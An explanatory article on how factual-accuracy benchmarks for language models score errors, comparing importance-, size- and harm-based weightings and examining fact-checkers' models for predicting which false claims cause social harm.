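# Weighting factual errors by their social context

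## How factual accuracy is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes make false statements when they answer questions. Researchers and AI companies measure how often this happens by comparing a model's statements with a source they trust and reporting the share that are wrong. Most of these measurements count every error equally. If errors were weighted by social context, an error likely to do more harm because of the religious, ethnic or political setting it reaches would count more heavily against a model than an equally false statement that harms nobody.

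### Claims, errors and trusted sources

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and how many prizes she won. A factual error is a claim in an answer that is false when checked against a trusted source. That source might be an encyclopedia, an official record or a reference answer that two people agreed on independently. Researchers also use the looser term "hallucination", which also covers statements with no evidence behind them.

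This definition misses some misleading text. Ehud Reiter's blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* repeats an example from basketball reporting, in which a summary credits one player with 18 points for the Grizzlies and adds that Isaiah Thomas had 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. A checker who assesses each claim separately will pass both, but most readers will wrongly conclude that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would call that a hallucination, but the standard scoring procedures have no category for it.

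### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which testers can compare models. For factual knowledge the usual form is a list of short questions. Writers compose each question so that it has one indisputable answer, and they record that answer. The model under test replies to every question. A grader, nowadays usually another language model, compares each reply with the recorded answer and labels it. The testers then divide:

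$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions asked}}$$

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI. One trainer wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a supporting web page. A second trainer answered without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. At least one of four OpenAI models also had to answer each question incorrectly, so the set was designed to produce low scores.

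The grader could label a reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the other 35%. Which model is more accurate depends on how much credit one gives for declining to guess.

Wei and colleagues suggested a scoring rule in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention (declining to answer) earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *p* points, with testers choosing *p*. At *p* = 9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than nine in ten of its attempted answers right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sets *p* at 1 for a benchmark of 6,000 hard questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its index is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number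 of questions and multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. Under either setting, every wrong answer carries the same penalty, so a model would lose as many points for a wrong drug dose as for a wrong software version number.

Some of the recorded answers are also faulty. A third trainer answered 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, and Wei and colleagues estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark was defective. Reputable sources sometimes conflict, as history.com and Wikipedia do on the date Richard Nixon left the Naval Reserve. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions to remove incorrect labels and duplicates. A 3% defect rate matters little for a model that is wrong 60% of the time, but it is as large as the error rate of a model that is wrong 3% of the time.

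### Claim-level checking

A single label fits a one-line answer. It fits a biography badly, since a biography makes dozens of claims and some will be true. The now standard way round this goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They sampled 183 people who had Wikipedia pages and prompted three systems of the day to write a biography of each. Annotators split every biography into "atomic facts", short statements holding one piece of information apiece, working from a first draft that a language model supplied. Other annotators looked the statements up in English Wikipedia and marked each one as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. The score of an answer is its precision:

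$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

A model's FActScore is the average precision of its answers, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Judging by the published figures, an irrelevant statement lowers the score as much as an unsupported one. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 atomic facts, and human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge each fact against them. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores.

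Precision doesn't measure what an answer omits. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England in which every statement is accurate, but which never explains how Mary returned to the line of succession and became queen.

Min and colleagues also state the method's three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, the source does not contradict itself, and every atomic fact in an answer is equally important. They chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the first two, and they warn against using the method on debatable facts. No choice of subject makes the third assumption true. For example, one PerplexityAI error they examined gave 2023 instead of 2020 as the year Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, and another called a baseball player Pitcher of the Year instead of Pitcher of the Week,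 but the method counts each as one unsupported fact. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates all three assumptions.

In practice, the trusted source is very often Wikipedia. It is a source for roughly 3,500 of the SimpleQA questions, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) requires it for every question in its test of what models know from memory. Wikipedia works well for settled facts, but less well for events a few hours old or matters where communities dispute the record.

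### Equal weights are also weights

Both procedures compute the same sum. Let $e_i$ be 1 if item *i* is an error and 0 if it is not, and let $w_i$ be its weight, the number that multiplies the error before it enters the total:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

When every $w_i$ is 1, *E* is the error rate if the items are questions, or 1 minus the precision if they are the claims in one answer. The formula does not require equal weights; choosing them reflects a judgment that all errors matter equally. That judgment may be right for many purposes, and it spares testers from arguing about what matters. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, reject it because a mistake about what the user asked then counts no more than a mistake about a side detail.

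Errors with the same nominal weight can also affect the score differently. FActScore averages within each answer before it averages across answers, so a single error lowers an answer's score by 10 points if the answer has ten claims and by 2.5 points if it has forty. In Cheng and colleagues' image test, annotators mark facts as essential or non-essential, but a contradiction of either kind fails the whole answer. One response described a mural correctly on all four essential points but failed because it put the artist's signature in white inside the painting, when the name appears in black below it. Another failed because it named the wrong genus for a butterfly, which was all the user had asked for. An error's effect on the score therefore depends on the answer's length and the method of aggregation, but not, in any of these schemes, on what the error does to anyone.

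Suppose two answers make ten claims each, and each gets nine right. One reports an air crash and names the wrong type of aircraft. The other reports a violent attack and names the wrong religion for the suspect. Both have a precision of 90%, and both fail under a rule that rejects any answer containing an error. The errors also have the same form, since each replaces one attribute of one thing with another. But the wrong aircraft type will mostly bother the manufacturer and people who know about aircraft, while the wrong religion could direct anger over the attack at people of that religion who had nothing to do with it.

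Whether errors should carry different weights is a separate question from whether social context should help set those weights. A hospital might well weight errors differently, because a wrong dose is worse than a misspelt ward name, and it could do so without any view on religion or politics. Someone might accept that reasoning and still object to using social context, perhaps because judges would never agree on which settings are dangerous or because the power to decide would itself be political.

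Severity is how bad an error is, though people use the word for several different things at once. Harm is damage that an error causes, or helps to cause, to the interests of a person, a group or society. Social context is the facts about audience, place, time and relations between groups that change what an error does. With a weight based on social context, the same false sentence about the suspect could be weighted differently in a town where two communities get on well than in a town that had riots last week.

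### Accuracy in late 2026

Models now make far fewer factual errors than they did when researchers devised these procedures. When Jackson and colleagues published their benchmark in November 2025, the best model answered 39% of the questions correctly, and the best index score was 4.8. On the testing company's current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the best figures are 68% and 54, even though the company made the set harder in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy. Models have also learned to decline to answer. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get fully right. GPT-5's rate was 81% in 2025, and the lowest rate now is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

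Company figures show the same pattern, though with some noise. OpenAI put the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra at 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found that the company changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% around the launch, then changed them back. Forlini also quotes two Stanford researchers who complain that OpenAI does not disclose the number of test items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. One measure records whether a response contains any error. OpenAI expects error rates on such conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

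The best models rarely make mistakes on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary problems, such as counting the objects in a picture or following a formatting rule. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on all sixteen tries at a group of four closely related problems. These problems test little factual knowledge, so the scores measure reliability more than knowledge. The grading was again yes or no, although 40% of the failed answers were off by one or had a single wrong element.

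Low error rates make the mix of errors more important for comparing models. The total harm from a model's errors is the number of answers times the error rate times the average harm per error, so it falls with the error rate if the mix stays the same. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, the share of wrong answers ranged from 19.3% to 90.5%, and a gap of more than four to one usually settles a comparison. On the problems of Kelly and colleagues, the two best models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, failed 2.2% and 2.7% of the time on a single try, a difference within the margin of error. If those were their factual error rates, Astra would do more harm than Sol once its average error was 25% more harmful. Reiter also argues that a system with more errors can be the better one if fewer of them are damaging.

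The mix probably won't stay the same, because the remaining errors cluster. ChatGPT's precision in the 2023 biographies dropped from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive civic topics. The recurring faults were presenting outdated information as current and presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A suspect first named in the news this morning is very obscure, and whatever a model can find about that person is likely to be recent, thin and partly contradictory.

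## Importance, size and harm as meanings of severity

A person who calls one factual error worse than another may mean that it does more to spoil the answer, that it is further from the truth, or that it hurts somebody more. These meanings often coincide. If a patient asks for the dose of a drug and a chatbot gives ten times the right figure, the error is severe in all three senses. But an error can also be severe in only one sense, and researchers have built metrics on each of them, often under the same name. Anyone who wants to weight errors by social context has to decide which of the three the weight should measure.

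### What the three words mean

Importance is how central a false claim is to what the user asked. For example, dating the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1899, ten years late, is an important error if the user asked when the tower opened, but not if the user wanted a restaurant nearby.

Size is how far a false claim is from the truth, ranging from a slip to an invention. It does not depend on the question asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of two false claims about the solar system. The claim that it has nine planets is much closer to the truth than the claim that it has nine billion.

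Subtraction gives the size of an error in a number, but most claims are not numbers, and philosophers have found it hard to say what closeness to the truth is in general. Karl Popper proposed in the 1960s that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and no more false ones, or fewer false consequences and no fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller each proved that, on this definition, no false theory is ever closer to the truth than any other. When a false theory gains a true consequence, it also gains a false one, because combining the new truth with a falsehood already in the theory makes another false statement. Many later definitions avoid this result, but they rank falsehoods differently. If a news summary gets a suspect's religion wrong, someone has to decide how to measure the distance between the stated religion and the right one,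 and shared doctrine would give a different ranking from shared history.

Harm, in the sense of damage to somebody's interests, implies a comparison with how things would otherwise have gone. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) makes the comparison exact. Let $u$ be how well off a person ends up after some act, $u'$ how well off they would have been had the act been different, and $d$ a default level that they could reasonably expect. If the act caused the outcome, then

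$$\text{harm} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,\,u') - u\bigr)$$

and if there are several alternatives to the act, the one that gives the largest figure counts. Suppose customers avoid a shop because they believe a false claim about its owner. The shop normally takes $500 a day, would have taken $700 that day because of a festival, and takes $300. The lower of 500 and 700 is 500, so the harm is $200. The default comes from custom and circumstance. For a waiter's tip, *Quantifying Harm* sets it at 20% of the bill, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which gives a yes-or-no version of the definition, treats the default as something that varies with context. Harm therefore always refers to a setting. An evaluator who scores an answer before anybody has read it can only estimate expected harm, which is each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up.

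An error's importance, size and harm can differ. If a user asks how many planets there are and the answer given is nine, the error is as important as an error can be, but it is only off by one and harms nobody. An answer of nine billion would be equally important and much further off, but if anything less harmful, because nobody would believe it.

### Importance: the VITAL metrics

Wanner and colleagues based their VITAL metrics on claim-level precision, the share of an answer's claims that a trusted source supports, but added a step before the claims are checked. A language model (GPT-4o in their tests) ranks the claims by how directly they address the user's query and labels each one vital, okay or less important. It is instructed to ignore whether a claim is true, since a wrong answer to the query should still rank at the top. In one example, the query is who wrote "I Wanna Dance with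 Somebody", and the answer contains 22 claims. The two that name the songwriters are vital, and sixteen, including one about the song's upbeat tempo, are less important.

Vital precision is ordinary precision restricted to the vital claims:

$$\text{vital precision} = \frac{\text{supported vital claims}}{\text{all vital claims}}$$

A second metric is a flag on the whole response:

$$\text{flag} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one vital claim is unsupported} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

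To test these, Wanner and colleagues assembled VITALERRORS, a set of 6,733 queries from six existing collections. Some have a single answer and others are open-ended, such as a request for a biography. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in reply to each query, and then produced one version of the paragraph with the key fact removed and another with the key fact falsified, leaving the rest alone as far as possible. Asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the unaltered answer has the Apache and the falsified one has the Sioux. (The falsified answer then goes on to mention his band of the Chiricahua Apache, so it also contradicts itself.)

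| | Unaltered answer | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|
| *Single-answer queries* | | |
| Ordinary precision | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Answers flagged | 45.0% | 89.5% |
| *Open-ended queries* | | |
| Ordinary precision | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Vital precision | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Answers flagged | 52.7% | 73.8% |

Ordinary precision drops by only about 5 to 7% when the one thing the user wanted to know is wrong. A reply to a single-answer query contains 22 claims on average, so the true claims outweigh the false one. Vital precision, which averages over only the four or five claims labelled vital, falls by a third. On open-ended queries, vital precision does little better than ordinary precision. About eleven claims in each of those answers are labelled vital, and Wanner and colleagues concede that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more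 in a biography than their birthplace.

The flag marks 89.5% of falsified answers, but also 45% of unaltered ones. Some of the flagged unaltered answers will contain real mistakes by GPT-4o, and others will contain vital claims that are true but missing from the reference document. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a particular answer has its central fact wrong, and the useful information is the difference between the two rates.

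VITAL in effect gives vital claims a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. *MAD-Fact* (2025) keeps every claim and weights each by its place in a hierarchy of importance. The weighted precision is then 1 minus the weighted error rate *E* from the previous section.

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) apply the same idea to omissions. A model judge rates each fact that an answer might have included from 1 to 5, once for relevance to the query and once for salience, and the fact's importance is a weighted sum of the two ratings. They define salience as how central the fact is to the topic, but their instructions to the judge define it as how important the fact is for answering the query, so the two ratings probably overlap considerably. In their tests, models covered the few most important facts better than the full set of relevant ones.

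There is no settled way to choose the weights. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily with a claim's rank, but kept them out of the main metrics because using them assumes that every claim matters strictly more than the one below it. They leave the choice of weights open and suggest that it would have to follow users' preferences and might change with the topic.

### Size: ERRORQUAKE

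In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) borrowed a method from seismology. A language model wrote 10,000 questions across eight domains, including law, biology and finance, and 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered them. Other language models scored each response from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, a response built around a wrong central claim scores 3, and one that invents a statute or a court case scores 4.

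Seismologists describe how often earthquakes of different strengths occur with the Gutenberg–Richter relation, and Wang fits the same line to errors:

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - b\,m$$

Here $N(M \ge m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$, $a$ reflects the total number of errors, and the slope $b$ is how quickly the count falls as severity rises. Each extra point on the scale divides the count by $10^b$. With $b = 1$, a model makes a tenth as many errors at severity 3 or above as at 2 or above. With $b = 0.65$, it makes between a fifth and a quarter as many, so a lower $b$ means that a larger share of the model's errors are severe.

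Among the 210 possible pairs of the 21 models, Wang counts 85 in which the two models have error rates within five percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Wang concludes that two models can be equally accurate and still differ in how badly they fail, and that testers should publish the slope next to the error rate.

The figure of 85 is doubtful because it rests on what Wang calls human-consensus scores, and the model judges alone yield 31 pairs. In the largest human study that Wang describes, three raters scored 519 responses from 15 models, and 15 models make only 105 pairs. The leading example is also weak. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both err on 58.6% of questions, and their slopes of 0.655 and 1.122 should mean that DeepSeek's errors are much more severe. But Wang's table of the errors shows nearly identical rates at severity 3 or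 above, 4,261 and 4,260 per million queries, and at 2.5 or above Ministral has more, 18,291 against 11,028. The slopes are misleading because the fitting procedure chooses a different starting point for each model. In the full results, DeepSeek's line begins at 0.5 and covers all of its errors, while Ministral's begins at 2.5 and covers only the most severe.

Plain counts support the general idea better than the slopes do. When Wang compared the number of errors at 3 or above, 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. For example, EuroLLM-9B errs on 34.4% of questions and Gemma-3-4B on 38.7%, but Gemma's rate of errors at 3 or above is three and a half times EuroLLM's.

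Those counts still depend on the model judges, whose agreement on individual responses was low (an intraclass correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be perfect). An expert who reviewed 340 responses that the judges had scored at 2 thought a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. Four of the eight criteria that Wang registered in advance were not met. Small errors on easy questions did not predict the number of catastrophic errors on hard ones well enough. Merging the nine levels into five preserved almost none of the ranking of models, which is worrying because the judges seldom agreed on the scale's finer distinctions. Wang also reports that larger models have heavier tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between model size and slope. If every model's line starts at 1.5 instead, the correlation becomes +0.84. Wang regards both correlations as real and as describing different parts of the curve, but they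 support opposite conclusions about whether larger models fail worse.

The study tested no proprietary or reasoning models, and its largest model has about 37 billion active parameters. Most of the models got at least half of the questions wrong. The leading models of late 2026 make far fewer errors, and it is not known whether those errors have a similar spread.

Wang's scale is the closest thing in the literature to a measure of size, but its levels don't depend on size alone. An obscure event placed in the wrong decade scores 1, while a major event placed in the wrong year scores 2, so the date that is further off gets the lower score. Some levels depend on whether the claim is central to the query, which is importance, and others on whether a typical reader would rely on it, which is closer to harm. The top two levels are fabrications by definition, which partly explains Wang's finding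 that high-severity errors are more often fabrications than low-severity ones.

Optical character recognition, the conversion of page images into text, offers a purer measure of size, because a program can count the characters that differ. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, show that this count is a poor guide to the damage. One of their systems misread "strategically" as "strategicallv", and another turned the agency acronym AGFD into ACFD. Each error is one wrong letter, but any reader will correct the adverb, while nobody can tell from the page that the acronym is wrong. Instead of counting each wrong character as 1, Nguyen and Zang give it a severity between 0 and 1, which a language model assigns according to whether a reader could notice and repair the mistake. This helped to find the errors most worth checking, but for scoring a whole transcription, a plain count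 that ignored case and punctuation matched readers' ratings at least as well. Repairability would also do little to sort a chatbot's errors by severity, because most of them are fluent and plausible, and a reader who doesn't already know the answer wouldn't notice them.

### Harm: risk-sensitive scoring of medical answers

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, starts from what a patient might do after reading an answer. Doshi drew up lists of phrases that could hurt someone who acted on them. They cover instructions to start or stop a treatment, statements that a patient must not take something, doses, advice on whether to seek urgent care, high-risk drugs such as insulin, and overconfident assertions. Each phrase $p$ has a weight $w_p$, which Doshi set by hand. If $n_p(x)$ is 1 when the phrase appears in response $x$ and 0 when it does not, and $|x|$ is the length of the response in tokens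 (words or pieces of words), then

$$\text{risk score}(x) = \frac{\sum_p w_p\, n_p(x)}{1 + \log(1 + |x|)}$$

The denominator stops long answers from scoring high just because they are long. One phrase of weight 1 gives a score of 0.25 in a 20-token answer and 0.16 in a 200-token answer.

Doshi ran this on 200 invented patient questions and three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of small research models. The largest gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and urgency advice in 33.5%, compared with 2.5% and 2% for the middle size. Scores rose when the prompt invited advice on managing a condition. The differences are large but hard to interpret, because no clinician judged whether any of the advice was bad.

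That omission is deliberate. Doshi states that the score does not assess correctness and that a risky phrase is a signal, not proof of a mistake. In one test question, a patient has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for a few hours and wonders whether to wait it out at home. "Go to the emergency room" is sound advice but scores above zero because it contains an urgency cue, while "This is probably a pulled muscle" could be fatal and may well score zero because it contains no instruction, dose or drug. Doshi does weight phrases that discourage people from seeking care more heavily than ordinary urgency cues, but an answer can discourage someone without using any of them.

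The risk score therefore does not measure accuracy. In terms of the weighted error rate, Doshi supplies something like the weight $w_i$ but leaves out the error term $e_i$. Including $e_i$ would fix the emergency room example, because a true statement has $e_i = 0$ and adds nothing to the total, however dangerous its wording. It would not fix the pulled muscle example, where the claim is false but has a weight of zero, so the error still adds nothing. A weight for harm has to depend on what would happen if somebody believed the claim, and a list of phrases is a poor guide to that.

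Other researchers judge truth and harm separately. In *Beyond Truth Discovery*, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) extract false claims from social media posts about hurricanes and wildfires and check them against evidence. Annotators then rate how believable each claim is and how harmful it would be if people believed it, and severity combines the two ratings. The claim that hurricanes are named at random is false, but few people would believe it and it would not hurt them. The claim that a $750 relief payment is a loan could stop survivors from applying for money they need.

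Researchers can see how far falsity and harm overlap when annotators judge them independently. *DariMis* (Baktash, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) labelled 9,224 YouTube videos in Dari, one of Afghanistan's main languages, for truth and potential harm. Of the 2,082 false videos, annotators rated 919 low in harm, 786 medium and 377 high. Of the 1,607 true ones, they rated 16 medium and none high. Falsity and harm clearly go together in this dataset, and a filter for false videos would find most of those rated high in harm. Still, annotators rated 44% of the false videos low in harm.

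### A false aside about a temple

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the architecture of a small town. The answer makes twenty claims, on subjects such as the arcades on the square, the town hall and the local brick. One claim, made in passing, is that members of one of the town's two religious communities burned down the other's temple in 1893. The temple did burn down that year, but lightning caused the fire. The other nineteen claims are true.

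One of the 20 claims is false, so ordinary precision is 95%. In VITAL, the false claim about who burned down a building in 1893 would most likely get the label "less important", because it is background to a question about architecture. Vital precision would then be 100%, and the answer wouldn't be flagged. Weighting every claim by importance doesn't help either. If eight claims are vital, six okay and six less important, with illustrative weights of 3, 2 and 1, the weights add up to 42 and the false claim accounts for 1 of them. Weighted precision is therefore 97.6%, which is higher than ordinary precision.

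VITAL is working as intended here, because Wanner and colleagues designed it to detect whether the user got a right answer to the question, and this user did. If the question had been what happened to the temple, the same sentence would have been vital and VITAL would have flagged it. The accusation and the people accused would have been the same in both cases.

There is still a case for using importance as a stand-in for harm. People act on what they asked about, and Wanner and colleagues suppose that users pay most attention to the part of a response that answers the question. That is surely right for a drug dose, and it may partly apply to the temple, since a reader interested in arcades might skim past the sentence. But readers who double-check anything will probably check what they asked about, and people can still remember an unchecked aside or share it by itself in a screenshot.

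The size of the error is hard to settle. The claim has the building, the fire and the year right and only the cause wrong, so the error could count as small. On Wang's scale, a judge could reasonably give the answer a 1, for a wrong detail in an essentially correct response, or a 3.5, for a confident invention confined to one place. Either way, the score should be the same whichever community the sentence accuses, because lightning caused the fire and both accusations are equally wrong. But if one community is a small minority whose neighbours attacked it last month, accusing it could do far more harm than accusing the other.

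Doshi's score for the answer is zero, as expected of a medical tool. A civic version with a list of inflammatory phrases would have the same problem as before. The sentence contains no threat, insult or call to action, and a list broad enough to catch "burned down the temple" would also catch accurate histories of temple burnings.

This error rates high only when severity means harm, and how high depends on who reads it. One reader might be an architecture student on another continent who needs two paragraphs for an essay. Another might live in the town and post the answer to a neighbourhood group a few days after a fight at the temple site. The expected harm is close to zero for the student and possibly grave for the resident. All three metrics give both readers the same result because none has a variable for the audience, place or time. VITAL's labels depend on the query and the claims.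 Wang's judges work from the response, a reference answer and a rubric that assumes one typical reader. Doshi's score depends only on the wording of the response.

It is technically possible to rate how safe an answer is for a particular user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. A model judge rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile written by a health or finance professional. With the profile, ratings of the same answers fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users, but stayed at 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against human ratings, and they advise caution about the exact figures. In a second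 experiment, they added up to five facts about the user to the question so that the chatbot could adapt its answer, but a gap between the ratings with and without the profile remained.

Those profiles describe the person who asks, since bad advice on debt or medication mostly hurts whoever takes it. The resident who asks about the town's architecture is in no danger from the answer, but members of the accused community are, and they may never see it. To capture that risk, a user profile would have to include the user's community and the relations between the two communities, and much of that is information about the town.

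## How a false claim comes to cause harm

To weight the false sentence about the temple differently for the student and the resident, an evaluator needs an account of how a false claim leads to harm. Fact-checkers have developed such accounts because they come across far more false claims than they can investigate, and they want to start with the ones that could do the most damage.

### Three questions about a claim

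*Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) defines harm as a substantive injury to somebody's interests that others can objectively verify, such as damage to health, violence, distorted public policy or losses to businesses. Mistaken beliefs and fleeting emotions do not qualify. Before concluding that a claim could do harm, a fact-checker who uses the model needs earlier research showing that claims of the same kind have contributed to the same harm, and facts about the claim, its audience and its setting showing that the harm could happen now. The fact-checker establishes those facts by asking three questions in order.

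The fact-checker first asks whether people who believed the claim would have a substantially false picture of events. If a news report names the wrong type of aircraft in a crash, readers still learn that a plane crashed, why it did and how many people died. Cunliffe-Jones calls such a report narrowly inaccurate, and the fact-checker assesses it no further. The fact-checker goes on to the next question if a report says that a healthy person has died or that the losing candidate won an election, or if a set of true statements misleads by leaving out their context.

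An error can give a reader a substantially false picture of one subject but not of another. The cause of the temple fire doesn't affect a reader's understanding of the town's architecture, but it greatly affects what the reader thinks of the community blamed for the fire. A fact-checker who judged the sentence only as part of an answer about buildings would miss the second effect.

If the picture is false, the fact-checker asks whether enough people believe the claim for a particular harm to follow. How many is enough depends on the harm. In 2016, many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant, and it took only one of them to attack the restaurant. Hurting a large company through a boycott or changing an election result takes thousands. The fact-checker estimates how many people must act,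 on a scale from one to thousands, and compares that with the spread of the claim and the replies to it. If there are no replies, Cunliffe-Jones suggests judging the claim's credibility by how plausible it is, how easy it is to take in, how often people have heard it or something that fits with it, how strongly it affects their emotions, and how much they trust its source.

In a few kinds of cases, a false claim can cause harm even if nobody believes it. It can damage the mental health of someone who is already traumatised, lure people into downloading a computer virus, or put a wrong number into a bureaucratic procedure that uses the number whether or not officials believe it.

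Finally, the fact-checker asks whether the believers are able and motivated to act, either now or after hearing similar claims many more times. The student on another continent may fully believe the sentence about the temple but have no means or reason to act on it, while the resident, or someone in the neighbourhood group, may have both. The model therefore gives different results for the two readers.

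### The evidence for the three questions

The model first appeared in *Fake News* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2025), which reviews 250 cases of false or misleading information over four years of research. Cunliffe-Jones compared claims that had contributed to harm with similar claims that had not, and drew the three questions from the differences. This is a sensible way to find possible causes, but the same cases cannot also test whether the questions predict harm. The claims all circulated in Africa, and fact-checkers had already chosen them as worth checking, so they may not represent false claims in general, let alone chatbot errors.

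The fact-checking organisations Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact helped turn the model into questionnaires and tested them on 100 false claims over six months in 2024. They used seven questions when choosing what to check and fourteen after finishing a check, according to *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, a report from CAMRI, the University of Westminster institute where Cunliffe-Jones is a visiting researcher. Two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the trial independently and found that the shorter questionnaire helped users notice possible harms they had missed and quickly discard inconsequential claims. They also warned that different people and organisations would struggle to apply such a complex model in the same way.

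Fact-checkers in the Middle East have since tried the model too, and in 2026 researchers are using it in a study of AI-generated misinformation for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. There is still no comparison between the model's predictions and what later happened. Cunliffe-Jones names that comparison as a goal for 2026 and likens the work to weather forecasting, which improved as forecasters got better models and more data. But a fact-checker's predictions are harder to test than a forecast of rain, which can be checked the next day. If a fact-checker says that a claim could cause a riot and no riot follows, that does not prove the fact-checker wrong, and publishing a correction may have helped to prevent one.

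### The five dimensions of FABLE

Sehat, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers in 15 countries about how they choose what to check. All 23 gave priority to claims that could lead to physical harm by provoking attacks or encouraging bad decisions about health. Few had a systematic method. Most decided case by case, in team discussions or on a senior colleague's advice. Some felt pressure to check stories that would bring visitors to their site, or to complete as many checks as possible for a platform that paid for each one.

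Interviewees also differed over what makes a claim urgent. Those working where false health claims are common worried about topics on which the public lacks good information, but those working where religious and political conflict is the main problem thought this lack of information unimportant. One interviewee in India pointed out that vaccine hesitancy was less of an issue there than in the United States because more people wanted the vaccine than could get it.

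Sehat and colleagues combined the interviews with earlier research to produce FABLE, a questionnaire with just over fifty yes-or-no questions. The name comes from the initials of its five dimensions.

| Dimension | A claim is more harmful if it... | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Social fragmentation | feeds distrust or division that builds up over time | Does it cast doubt on whether people in the community can trust each other? |
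| Actionability | spurs people to do something directly harmful | Does it blame a group that its audience has harmed before? |
| Believability | is convincing to a specific community | Is there little good public information that refutes it? |
| Likelihood of spread | reaches more people and places | Do the people sharing it have a large following? |
| Exploitativeness | plays on a group's fears or lack of resources | Does it make readers afraid or uneasy? |

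Besides asking about groups that the audience has harmed before, FABLE asks whether the audience has recently done harm and whether local circumstances might amplify the effect. These questions about the setting would separate the student from the resident, but they are crude because each answer is worth one point. A town with a mild old rivalry and a town that had riots last week could both get a "yes" for local circumstances, and FABLE has no rule for distinguishing them.

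Other questions fit social media posts much better than chatbot answers. A chatbot's reply has no hashtags, and it usually goes to one person in private. Sehat and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to judge how far rumours had spread on encrypted messaging apps. It is similarly hard for outsiders to tell how many people received the same false answer from a chatbot, though the company that runs it is much better placed to know.

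### Why Sehat and colleagues refuse a single ranking

In FABLE, Sehat and colleagues distinguish the kind of harm, such as physical, reputational or political harm, from things that vary in degree, such as how many people see a claim. Claims that could cause the same kind of harm are fairly easy to rank by degree. If two posts recommend the same poisonous remedy and one has ten times as many readers, that one is more urgent. But to rank a post that reveals somebody's home address against one that misleads voters about an election, someone has to weigh danger to a person against damage to democracy. A FABLE analysis doesn't produce a single number that ranks all claims, and Sehat and colleagues leave such decisions to each organisation's policy and to expert or community consensus, except that they think imminent physical danger should come first.

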